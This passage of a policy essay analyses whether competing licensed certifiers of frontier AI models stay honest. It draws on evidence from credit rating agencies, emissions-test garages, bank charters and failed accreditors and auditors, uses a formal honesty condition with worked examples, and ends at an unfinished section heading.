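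Ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) larger, roughly one company in five was rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine, and became statistically less certain, when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in 17. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

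Ratings also became worse at their main purpose, which is to separate risky borrowers from safe ones. Bonds with better ratings normally pay lower interest, because investors think them safer. This relationship weakened by a third as Fitch's share rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Becker and Milbourn also looked at which companies defaulted within three years. Companies that S&P had rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default as those it had rated "investment grade" where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis.

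Fitch chose where to expand, so this was not an experiment. It might, for instance, have grown fastest in booming industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that its share followed industry profits or demand for debt. They also found that the other two agencies tended to give slightly lower ratings to the bonds Fitch rated, which is the reverse of the pattern across industries. The result is still open to dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* with the same measure of competition, weighing the pressure to inflate ratings against the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations.

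Becker and Milbourn do not think ratings shopping caused the decline. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds issued publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could not suppress a rating it disliked. They prefer an explanation based on reputation. An agency accepts the cost of rating accurately now because a good reputation will bring in business later. When a competitor is likely to take some of that business, the reputation is worth less and the agency has less reason to protect it.

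If they are right, compulsory disclosure would not be enough to keep AI certifiers strict, because a certifier could still soften its findings to keep the client for the next report. The reputational explanation is also an argument for limiting the number of certifiers, since each would then have more future profit to lose. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation seems to work best in the credit rating industry when competition is modest.

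### What happened when garages competed to inspect cars

Vehicle inspection is a closer match for the regulatory market. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. The driver chooses and pays the garage, but other people breathe most of the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compares pass rates at facilities with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year.

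Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this turned a little over 1 per cent of failures into passes. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a competitor within two blocks. The real effect may be larger, because drivers will travel much further than two blocks for a better result.

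Garages had good reason to be lenient. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year, and most garages earned far more from repairs than from inspections. Several comparisons suggest that competition for these customers, rather than something else about crowded areas, drove up the pass rate:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, such as those of police departments and universities, did not become more lenient when they had neighbours.
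- Competition had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- The effect was concentrated in cars from 2000 or earlier. Mechanics could erase the fault codes in a car's computer before the test, and the rules made this easier to get away with on older cars.

Bennett and colleagues still caution that they cannot establish causation definitively, because garages choose where to open.

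Leniency rose with the number of competitors up to about the fifth or sixth, and the first had about three times the average effect. If certifiers behaved like garages, capping an AI market at five certifiers, as Connecticut's pilot does, would therefore not remove the pressure to be lenient. New garages also responded to competition more strongly than established ones. AI certifiers would all be new at first, when they have little reputation to lose and most need clients.

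New York did oversee these garages, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, with at least one for every facility. Together with consumer complaints, the audits led the state to revoke 66 inspection licences and suspend 109.

Hadfield and Clark's AI certifiers could compete on price, which might make them less likely to compete through leniency than New York's emissions-testing garages. New York fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could not attract drivers with a discount. Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixed prices may push firms towards illegitimate ways of competing. For the largest AI developers, however, the fee would be a minor consideration. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years would care less about saving $2 million on certification than about a strict certifier delaying a major release by two months,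 so a lenient certifier could win its business without being the cheapest.

### Where competition has helped

Some studies have found the opposite. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found in 2008 that the content of insurance company ratings improved when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, the single established agency. Becker and Milbourn cite that study as a contrast to their own. They also cite evidence from Hong and Kacperczyk that competition has good effects among equity analysts, who forecast how companies will perform. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their recommendations, not by the companies they analyse. They also make short-term predictions, so investors soon learn who was wrong, whereas a bond may not come due for ten or even 20 years.

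Work on sovereign ratings, which assess governments' debts, suggests that the effect of competition depends on which agency gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have used leniency to gain share, so an entrant's leniency did not automatically spread to its rivals. The tendency to inflate ratings for this purpose weakened as regulators put more pressure on agencies.

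Among ordinary companies, competition can discourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only when they had competitors. Customers who disapprove of misconduct can punish it by switching to a competitor, if there is one. In New York, customers' freedom to switch had the opposite effect because the misconduct benefited them.

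Competitors also do not always seek the same customers. Thanassoulis (2022) argues in a theoretical paper that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by moving into niches. AI certifiers might specialise in biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A specialist with few close rivals could refuse an unreasonable client more easily, but it would also have some of a monopolist's freedom to charge high fees and reveal little.

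### Which of these markets AI certification would resemble

Competition makes certificates more accurate when the people who rely on them suffer from errors and can take their business elsewhere. Some AI buyers are in this position. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records will pay for evidence that the summaries are correct, but it has much less reason to pay for evidence that the model will not help a stranger make a pathogen. Safeguards against that misuse mainly protect people who never bought the product, and may make the model slightly worse for the hospital if it also refuses legitimate questions about microbiology. A developer with excellent safeguards would then gain little by proving how good they are, so it would have little reason to leave a vague certifier for a more revealing one.

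If developers had to compensate the people their models harmed, they and their insurers would want accurate assessments. Liability works better for moderate harms than for catastrophes, which could cost more than any company can pay. For the risks that the FRONTIER Act covers, the government has the strongest reason of any reader to want an accurate report, because it has to act for everyone who might be harmed.

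People who rely on certificates can punish a lenient certifier only if they discover its mistakes. They may discover everyday faults quickly. If a certifier vouches for a chatbot's accuracy and the chatbot invents legal cases, users will notice within days. But if the chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, this may never come to light, or may do so only after an attack. A certifier could overlook that danger for years and keep its good name, much as a rating agency can after misjudging a 20-year bond. Competition might therefore make certifiers more careful about common faults and laxer about rare, catastrophic ones. Back-checks would help because they could reveal a missed danger before anyone was hurt.

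Disclosure rules can fail to stop developers from shopping for a lenient certifier before a formal assessment begins. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report applies to the certifier a developer hires, so the developer could first ask several firms how they would judge its safeguards and then hire the most lenient one. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models the equivalent problem in finance, where outsiders cannot tell which agencies an issuer has approached, and notes that an agency rarely publishes a detailed report on a deal it did not rate. To prevent such shopping, a government would have to require certifiers to report preliminary opinions and lost clients as well as finished assessments.

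Making certification compulsory gives value even to certificates that nobody believes. A New York driver needed only a pass, whether or not anyone trusted the garage that issued it. Credit ratings have a similar legal value, because many rules on what banks, insurers and pension funds may hold refer to them. In a voluntary scheme with no legal reward, by contrast, a certificate's value depends on how much its readers trust it, so one from a certifier known for leniency is worth little. California's scheme is close to this. Under Ball's proposal, protection from lawsuits would make even a distrusted certificate valuable for as long as the certifier kept its licence.

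## When is the threat of losing a licence enough to keep a certifier honest?

The threat of losing its licence keeps a certifier honest if the expected loss of future profits is at least as large as the gain from being lenient. The expected loss depends on how profitable certification is, how often the government discovers leniency, and how often it then withdraws the licence. Competition tends to reduce certifiers' profits, but it can also make the government more willing to withdraw a licence, because clients can use other certifiers.

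### The honesty condition

Suppose a certifier earns a profit of π each year it keeps its licence. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on a dollar received next year. If δ is 0.9, the certifier values $10 million next year at $9 million now. A low δ may reflect impatience or doubt that the business will last.

The licence value is the present value of profits from next year onwards, δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, it is nine times the yearly profit, so a certifier that makes $8 million a year has a licence worth $72 million.

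Now suppose the certifier could pass a model that ought to fail. Its gain from this one lenient certificate is g, which might be a bribe, a promise of other work or the money it saves by skipping tests. The chance that it loses its licence as a result is q. This is the chance that the government discovers the leniency, multiplied by the chance that it then withdraws the licence. The certifier stays honest if

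g ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ)

A certifier stays honest if the gain from leniency is no larger than the value of its licence multiplied by q, the chance of losing it. For example, a certifier with a $72 million licence that could gain $10 million from leniency stays honest if q is at least 14 per cent. The same condition applies to a certifier considering leniency every year, since it faces the same choice each time.

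The condition does not include the harm a dangerous model might do. The threat of losing a $72 million licence can therefore deter a lapse that would cost society billions, provided the certifier would gain little from the lapse. But a self-interested certifier will not be more careful with a more dangerous model unless the government checks such models more closely or punishes lapses more reliably.

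The condition also assumes that an honest certifier never loses its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act it could, because a certifier that used the best available tests might still miss a serious fault. Suppose an honest certifier has a 5 per cent chance of losing its licence each year and a lenient one has an 18 per cent chance. Leniency then adds only 13 percentage points to the risk, and the licence is worth less because even an honest certifier may lose it. For a certifier making $8 million a year, the expected cost of a lenient certificate falls from $13.0 million to $6.5 million. Strict liability for results encourages certifiers to develop better tests, but if those tests do not yet exist, it can weaken the incentive to be honest.

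### Why honesty requires high profits

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied how future profits can guarantee good behaviour when buyers cannot check the quality of goods before they pay. In their model, if a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and stop buying from it.

The threat of losing customers is not enough to keep a firm honest if competition has driven prices down to cost. A firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will promise high quality, deliver low quality and keep the money it saves. A firm keeps its promises only if prices are far enough above cost for its future profits to exceed the gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that customers pay to "protection money".

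These profits attract new firms, which cannot win customers by cutting prices because customers would expect a cheap firm to cheat. They compete instead by spending on things they could not resell, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending uses up the excess profit and acts as collateral, since the firm loses its investment if customers leave. A certifier's investment in a specialised laboratory might work the same way, but only if the laboratory would be worth little without the licence. A certifier that could sell its equipment and tests to a developer would have less to lose.

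Profits are also a weak guarantee if they will soon end. If everyone knows when a firm will close, it has no reason to be honest in its last period. Customers then stop paying for quality in that period, so the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. A pilot scheme for certifiers with a fixed end date would have this problem unless a good record helped them to win licences afterwards. Political uncertainty has a milder effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that legislators will abolish the scheme, the value of the $72 million licence falls to $34 million. Expected growth has the opposite effect, so certifiers in a fast-growing market may have more to lose than their current profits suggest.

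Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, applied this reasoning to certifiers. His model resembles Lizzeri's market, in which products are worth up to $100. A monopoly certifier that revealed exact values in that market would charge $25 and earn an average of $12.50 per seller.

The seller of a worthless product could charge $100 with a false certificate but only $25 without one, so it would pay a bribe of up to $75. Buyers discover the product's true value when they use it, and then never trust the certifier again. The certifier refuses the bribe if $75 is no more than $12.50 × δ/(1 − δ), which requires a discount factor of at least 0.857. This is the honesty condition with q = 1, because cheating always ends the certifier's business.

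A lower fee makes honesty harder in two ways. With a $5 fee, the certifier attracts more sellers but earns only $4.50 per seller in the market. The largest bribe also rises to $95, because uncertified products now sell for only $5. The certifier needs a discount factor of at least 0.955 to refuse that bribe.

Adding certifiers has a similar effect. If two certifiers share the market at the original $25 fee, each earns half as much, but a dishonest seller will still offer either of them $75. The minimum discount factor rises to 0.923, and with ten certifiers it is 0.984. A certifier collects future profits from its whole market share but takes a bribe from one seller at a time, so a larger certifier has more to lose from cheating but no more to gain. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Several patient certifiers can all stay honest, but they must charge more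 than a single certifier would need to. When certifiers compete on price in his model, they undercut one another until they reach the lowest fee at which buyers still trust them, and at that fee only one can serve the market honestly.

He also shows that the fee may have to exceed the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit, though in the example this matters only if the discount factor lies between 0.854 and 0.857. The more useful lesson for a government is that fees close to cost give certifiers little reason to stay honest.

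To reduce conflicts of interest, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Andersen, had approved false accounts. Strausz argues that the separation could make auditors easier to corrupt, because it reduces the future income they would lose if caught. But Enron allegedly rewarded Andersen for favourable audits with other lucrative work, so the separation also makes bribes harder to disguise. Banning AI certifiers from selling other services to developers would involve the same trade-off.

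Making false certificates less valuable can also help keep certifiers honest. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, find that less precise certificates can reduce the threat of capture by limiting the bribes sellers will pay. If a certificate in Strausz's market showed only that a product was worth more than $50, the product would sell for $75. The seller of a worthless product would then pay at most $50 for a false certificate, compared with $75 if certificates were precise. This would help less where the law keeps uncertified AI models off the market, because even an imprecise certificate could then be worth a model's entire revenue.

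### How the number of certifiers changes the threat

Banking provides a closer parallel to licence withdrawal, because a government agency ends the bank's business. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) model banks that can either lend prudently or gamble with depositors' money. Gambling brings the bank a higher profit if it succeeds, but if it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors in full and the regulator revokes its right to operate. The bank lends prudently if its expected gain from gambling is no more than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of its future profits, a condition with the same form as the honesty condition.

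When banks compete harder for deposits, they pay higher interest and make less profit. Their charters, or licences to operate, become less valuable, so they have less reason to avoid gambling. Hellmann and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Michael Keeley, who linked reforms that increased competition among American banks to a fall in the value of their charters and a rise in bank failures during the 1980s.

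In their model, the regulator always closes an insolvent bank, but a government that catches a lenient certifier may hesitate to withdraw its licence, especially if nobody else can do the work. Removing one of two equal certifiers doubles the other's workload. Removing one of five gives each of the others 25 per cent more work, and removing one of ten gives them only 11 per cent more. Hadfield and Clark therefore say that the threat of withdrawal is realistic only if the market can support several certifiers and developers can switch between them fairly easily.

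An invented example shows how these two effects interact. Certifiers equally share a total profit of $40 million a year, and their discount factor is 0.9. A certifier gains $10 million by issuing a lenient certificate, and the government discovers 30 per cent of such certificates. When it discovers one, the chance that it withdraws the certifier's licence is 10 per cent if there are two certifiers, 60 per cent if there are five and 90 per cent if there are ten.

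| Certifiers | Yearly profit each | Licence value | Chance of withdrawal after discovery | Overall chance of losing the licence (q) | Expected loss | Does a $10m gain tempt the certifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20m | $180m | 10% | 3% | $5.4m | Yes |
| 5 | $8m | $72m | 60% | 18% | $13.0m | No |
| 10 | $4m | $36m | 90% | 27% | $9.7m | Yes |

Certifiers stay honest only in the market with five of them. With two, each certifier's licence is very valuable, but it has little fear of losing it. With ten, the government will almost certainly act on what it discovers, but each licence is worth much less.

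Adding certifiers strengthens the threat only if the chance of withdrawal grows by a larger proportion than the number of certifiers. When the number goes from two to five, it grows by a factor of two and a half while the chance of withdrawal rises sixfold, so the threat strengthens. When the number doubles from five to ten, the chance rises by only half, so the threat weakens. Since the chance cannot exceed 100 per cent, the threat must eventually weaken as more certifiers enter the market.

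Small changes in the assumptions alter how many certifiers can compete and still stay honest. Ten would stay honest if the government discovered 31 per cent of lenient certificates instead of 30. Five would stop being honest if price competition reduced the industry's total profit below about $31 million, which is quite possible, since cheaper certification is one of the benefits advocates expect from competition.

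Two certifiers would stay honest if the government withdrew the licence after 20 per cent of discoveries instead of 10. The government might reach that rate without new entrants by employing testers who could take over a failed certifier's clients, or by letting sound certificates remain valid while developers found a replacement, as the EU's AI Act does for up to nine months. These measures make withdrawal more believable without reducing anyone's profits, so they avoid the trade-off of adding certifiers.

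A government could also protect the value of a licence by setting a minimum fee. Hellmann and colleagues favour a comparable measure for banks, a ceiling on the interest they pay depositors. They argue that limiting the number of banks is not a full substitute, because the remaining banks would still bid against each other for deposits. They acknowledge that American banks in the 1960s and 1970s got around such ceilings by giving away toasters and opening extra branches. A certifier that could not lower its fee might similarly offer an easier assessment. New York's experience with fixed prices for emissions tests suggests this is a serious risk, so a minimum fee would need to come with frequent back-checks.

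### When leniency wins clients

The calculation so far assumes that the gain from leniency is the same in every market. The gain may be larger in a crowded market, because a lenient certifier has more rivals to take business from. Suppose a lenient certificate brings in $10 million and also attracts enough clients to capture a tenth of the rivals' profits for one year. With five certifiers, the rivals make $32 million between them, so the total gain rises to $13.2 million. This is slightly more than the expected loss of $13.0 million, so the five certifiers are no longer honest. With ten certifiers, the gain is $13.6 million and the expected loss is only $9.7 million.

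Hellmann and colleagues describe a similar "market-stealing effect" among banks. A bank that intends to gamble expects a higher margin on each deposit, so it has more reason than a prudent bank to outbid competitors for deposits. A certifier that skips expensive tests would likewise profit more from each new client and could afford to charge less.

A strict certifier may also lose existing clients. Suppose it has k clients of equal value, and one will leave for good unless its model passes. Leniency saves 1/k of the certifier's future profits, but with probability q it loses its licence and all of those profits. It stays honest only if q is at least 1/k. Higher fees don't change this threshold, because they raise the value of the client and the value of the licence in the same proportion.

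With the 18 per cent chance of withdrawal in the five-certifier example, each certifier would need at least six clients to stay honest. The five would therefore need at least 30 developers between them, but the FRONTIER Act would require only about five developers to hire a licensed certifier. If each certifier had one client, a strict certifier could lose its whole business, so it would do better to be lenient unless withdrawal was certain. If two certifiers shared the five developers, each would depend less on any one client, but the certifier with three clients would still need to face at least a one-third chance of withdrawal, and the one with two clients at least a half.

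These figures assume that a developer can find a more lenient certifier. If the government keeps every certifier strict, developers gain nothing by switching, and honest certifiers keep their business. A single lenient certifier can change this, because the others must then match it or lose clients. Strictness is therefore easier to maintain than to restore, so a government has good reason to act early against the first certifier that becomes lenient.

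### Certifiers with little to lose

The owners of a company usually have limited liability, so they can lose what they have invested but not their other wealth. If a start-up with $2 million in the bank is fined $50 million, it can pay only $2 million of the fine. Unlike a fine, licence withdrawal takes away future profits, so it works even if the certifier has no cash. But it has little effect on a certifier that does not expect future profits.

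A start-up certifier that will run out of money next month may agree to be lenient in exchange for enough money to stay in business, however valuable its licence would be to a financially sound company. Banks in trouble do something similar, which economists call gambling on resurrection. They take large risks because success would save them, and if they fail they lose little more than they would have lost anyway.

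An investigation can put a certifier in the same position. If one of the five certifiers in the example thinks it already has a 50 per cent chance of losing its licence over an earlier mistake, the expected cost of another lapse falls from $13.0 million to $6.5 million. The government should therefore finish investigations quickly and check a certifier's other work more closely in the meantime.

Withdrawal may also punish the wrong people. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the industry under a new name. A licensing authority would have to enforce this by checking who owns and manages each applicant. Even then, the engineers who approved a dangerous model might easily find jobs elsewhere, perhaps with a developer, while the investors bore the loss. Personal bans would give the people who make the decisions more to lose.

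A large accounting or engineering company that certified AI as a sideline would have more to lose than its AI licence, because a scandal could drive away its other clients. Andersen went bankrupt after the Enron scandal destroyed its credibility. But developers would also have more ways to reward such a company, since they could hire its other departments.

The government could require smaller certifiers to post a bond, which they would forfeit if they lost their licence. In the market with ten certifiers, a bond of slightly more than $1 million each would make up for low profits and close the gap, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. With two certifiers, the bond would have to exceed $150 million, because the government so rarely withdraws a licence.

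The cost of holding a bond also reduces a certifier's yearly profits, which makes its licence less valuable. Hellmann and colleagues find a similar problem with rules that make banks put more of their own capital at risk. If banks care enough about the future, the lost profit can outweigh the effect of the extra capital at stake, and the rules then make gambling more attractive. A government could reduce the cost of holding a bond by paying certifiers a market rate of interest on it.

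### Why withdrawal needs smaller penalties beneath it

If a government's only penalty is to withdraw a licence, it has no proportionate response to most of the violations it finds. If a certifier keeps poor records or skips one minor test, few officials would close it down and leave its clients without a certifier. They are more likely to do nothing, and certifiers will learn that small lapses go unpunished. A court may also be reluctant to uphold a withdrawal for anything but an extreme failure.

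Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose an enforcement pyramid for this kind of problem. Regulators begin with persuasion at the broad base and move up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) stresses that the gentle measures are likely to work only if the regulator is able and willing to escalate to the harshest. The government still needs the power to withdraw licences, but it should seldom have to use it if certifiers believe that repeated lapses will lead to withdrawal.

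Penalties for AI certifiers could escalate from a warning to extra back-checks at the certifier's expense, a fine, a ban on taking new clients, suspension and finally withdrawal of the licence. Fines and bans on new clients are especially useful when there are few certifiers, because existing clients can keep the one they have. Suspension is milder than withdrawal for the certifier, but while it lasts, clients have much the same problem of finding another certifier.

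Fines could make a large difference in the two-certifier example. The government withdraws the licence after one discovered lapse in ten, so a certifier's expected loss from a lapse is $5.4 million. Fining the certifier $20 million, a year's profit, after each of the other nine would add another $5.4 million. The total of $10.8 million would be enough to deter a lapse worth $10 million, without making withdrawal more common. With ten certifiers, fining each offender a year's profit whenever it kept its licence would add only about $0.1 million, because withdrawal already follows nine discoveries in ten.

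Making withdrawal mandatory, as the FRONTIER Act does for its listed findings, does not remove the government's reluctance to withdraw a licence. An official who thinks withdrawal is too harsh can avoid making the finding that triggers it, which may leave a real fault unrecorded. The bill also provides for corrective action, which could reduce this problem if the regulations include penalties severe enough to matter. EU officials can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, which makes it easier to match the penalty to the fault but also easier to be too lenient.

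Graduated penalties have a weakness when one lapse could be catastrophic. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* says that enforcement under the pyramid always starts at the bottom, typically with an appeal to social responsibility. A certifier that expected only a warning for its first offence could collect $10 million for a false certificate and behave well afterwards. A government could start with persuasion for honest errors and poor paperwork, but go straight to suspension or withdrawal if a certifier knowingly passed a dangerous model.

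## Do governments withdraw certifiers' licences in practice, and could they do so in AI?

Governments do withdraw certifiers' authority, but they often take years and rarely do it while many clients still depend on the certifier. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect this power to be more effective. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King describes a "stark binary incentive" for IVOs, which must deliver rigorous results or lose their licences. Governments have struggled to impose that choice in education, auditing, credit ratings and medical devices. Few organisations could replace a failed certifier in frontier AI, though the July text of the bill would let a developer keep its models on the market while it looked for another certifier.

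### ACICS: removed, restored and removed again

American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges approved by a private accreditor that the US Education Department recognises. Colleges choose their accreditor and pay its fees, so recognition works much like a certifier's licence. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) specialised in for-profit colleges. It kept campuses of Corinthian Colleges accredited until the chain collapsed in April 2015, although California had sued Corinthian in 2013 for misleading students about their job prospects. It also accredited ITT Technical Institute, another large chain, which closed in September 2016.

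The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS that same month and rejected its appeal in December. ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had failed to consider relevant evidence and sent the decision back to the department. Betsy DeVos, the new administration's education secretary, restored recognition in April while she reviewed the case and confirmed the restoration in November, although career staff had found that ACICS fell short on dozens of criteria. In 2020, *USA Today* reported that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota where its journalists could find no students or teachers. The next administration withdrew recognition again in 2021 and rejected the final appeal in August 2022, more than seven years after Corinthian's collapse.

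The first withdrawal gave nearly 250 colleges 18 months to find another accreditor or lose access to federal student aid. Many moved and some closed, but dozens still had no new accreditor when DeVos intervened. The failed first attempt had driven away most of ACICS's clients, leaving it with fewer than 30 colleges by the second withdrawal. This made the second withdrawal much easier to carry out.

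It is hard to tell whether other accreditors became stricter. At least one, the Accrediting Council for Continuing Education and Training, rejected a weak college in 2018. This was Virginia College, part of a chain with nearly 20,000 students. The college could stay with ACICS because DeVos had restored ACICS's recognition. That December, ACICS suspended the college's accreditation, and the chain closed almost immediately. Other accreditors' strictness had limited effect while a more lenient accreditor still had government recognition.

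### Arthur Andersen: from five large auditors to four

Arthur Andersen was one of the five accounting firms that audited most large American companies. It approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding its debts. In the autumn of 2001, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, began to investigate. The SEC had already fined Andersen $7 million that June for approving inflated profits at another client, Waste Management, but had let the firm keep auditing public companies.

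After Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, its auditor, Andersen, lasted nine months. Prosecutors indicted it in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Clients began to leave before the trial, and SEC rules made it impossible for the firm to continue once it was convicted, so this was not an orderly licence withdrawal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had hardly any business left.

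Andersen had audited more than 2,000 public companies. The SEC let those whose audits were unfinished file unaudited accounts and replace them with audited ones within 60 days. Most found a new auditor within months, nearly always one of the four large firms that remained. According to a 2003 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), those four audited 78 per cent of American public companies, which made 99 per cent of all public companies' sales.

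There is some evidence that the surviving auditors became stricter. Cahan and Zhang (2006), in *After Enron*, found that Andersen's former clients reported profits more conservatively than their new auditors' existing clients did. The new auditors probably feared lawsuits over accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress also passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and created a new audit regulator in 2002, so the effect of Andersen's collapse is difficult to isolate.

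The collapse also made governments more reluctant to lose another large auditor. In 2005, KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. A conviction might have left only three large firms, and many observers thought prosecutors settled for that reason.

### Egan-Jones: a small agency loses part of its registration

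Egan-Jones is a small American credit rating agency that investors, rather than bond issuers, have traditionally paid. In 2008, it applied to the SEC to register as a rating agency for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) and government debt. It claimed to have rated 150 issuers of asset-backed securities and 50 issuers of government debt, but it had published no such ratings. The SEC accepted the application, started proceedings in April 2012 and reached a settlement in January 2013. Egan-Jones and its president, Sean Egan, accepted a ban of at least 18 months on issuing officially recognised ratings in those two categories.

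The government therefore took about four and a half years to act on a false statement it could have checked when it received the application. The ban did little harm to clients because Egan-Jones had a very small share of the two markets, which other agencies already covered, and could still rate companies, banks and insurers.

Other agencies had no obvious reason to become stricter, because the case concerned a false application rather than lenient ratings. A better test came in January 2015, when the SEC accused Standard & Poor's of misleading investors about how it rated some bonds backed by commercial mortgages. S&P agreed to pay the SEC $58 million and to stop rating one type of these bonds for a year, but kept the rest of its business. The SEC could therefore penalise a dominant agency without leaving thousands of borrowers unrated, but the penalty put only a small part of S&P's future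 profits at risk. Partial bans also did not stop Egan-Jones from breaking rules on conflicts of interest, for which it paid the SEC a further penalty in 2022.

### Breast implants and the shortage of notified bodies

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The French medical regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010 and took the implants off the market.

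TÜV Rheinland remained a notified body in Europe. It argued that PIP had deceived it too, and lawsuits over its liability went on for more than a decade. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

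The EU raised its requirements for all medical device certifiers, known as notified bodies, rather than making an example of one. From 2013, national and European officials assessed these bodies jointly, and the European Commission told them to make unannounced visits to factories. The number of notified bodies fell from more than 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. A new regulation then required every remaining body to apply for designation again, and only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in May 2021.

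In this case, the surviving certifiers did become stricter. They asked for more clinical evidence and took longer to examine it, partly because the new rules required it. There were also too few notified bodies, so a dissatisfied manufacturer would struggle to find another one, and certifiers had less need to please their clients.

As a result, manufacturers faced long delays. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Governments feared that hospitals would run short of safe devices, so in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for most others. Reducing the number of certifiers had raised standards for new certificates, but it also kept many devices on the market under their old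 certificates.

### Withdrawal is easiest when few clients need the certifier

These cases are famous ones, not a random sample, so they cannot show how often governments withdraw licences. They do suggest that withdrawal is harder when a certifier has a large share of the market. Bennett and colleagues found that New York State took away 66 garages' inspection licences in a single year. The state had thousands of other garages, and a driver whose garage lost its licence could often find another within a few blocks. No government in the four cases found it as easy to remove a certifier with a large market share.

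Delay can make withdrawal easier by giving clients time to leave. The Education Department had about a tenth as many ACICS colleges to deal with in 2022 as in 2016. But students kept enrolling at ACICS colleges in the meantime, and some lost their places when those colleges failed. A delay of several years would be much worse with a dangerous AI model.

A government that acts quickly runs a different risk, that its case will fail in court. The first decision against ACICS failed because officials had not considered all the evidence, and Andersen's conviction was overturned because of an error at the trial. ACICS survived because the department could restore its recognition, but Andersen's victory came too late to save the firm. A certifier with valuable clients therefore has good reason to seek a court order suspending the withdrawal, since winning the case later may not bring the clients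 back.

### How many developers would need a licensed certifier?

AI certifiers would have few clients, but very large ones. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the FRONTIER Act's top tier at roughly five companies. The most likely candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon easily earn enough to qualify, so their inclusion would depend mainly on whether they had trained a large enough model. The definition in the US House bill also covers developers operating in foreign commerce, which might bring in a Chinese company such as Alibaba or ByteDance. Five to ten companies seems plausible for the first few years.

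The number of developers the bill covers could grow as more pass both its thresholds, $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, unless the Commerce Department raises them. King would cover any developer that passed either threshold, which would speed this growth and include companies that spend heavily before they have much revenue. The change is meant to close a safety gap, but it would also give certifiers more potential clients.

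Money is unlikely to limit the number of certifiers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but does not conduct audits, offers a rough guide to the cost of specialist staff. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, a certifier with 50 specialists would cost $23 million a year. A developer that only just qualified for the top tier would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the whole certifier would cost 0.7 per cent of its AI budget.

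Five developers could therefore afford five certifiers, but with so few clients, each certifier would depend on one developer for all its income and so would not be independent.

### Who could replace a certifier that lost its licence?

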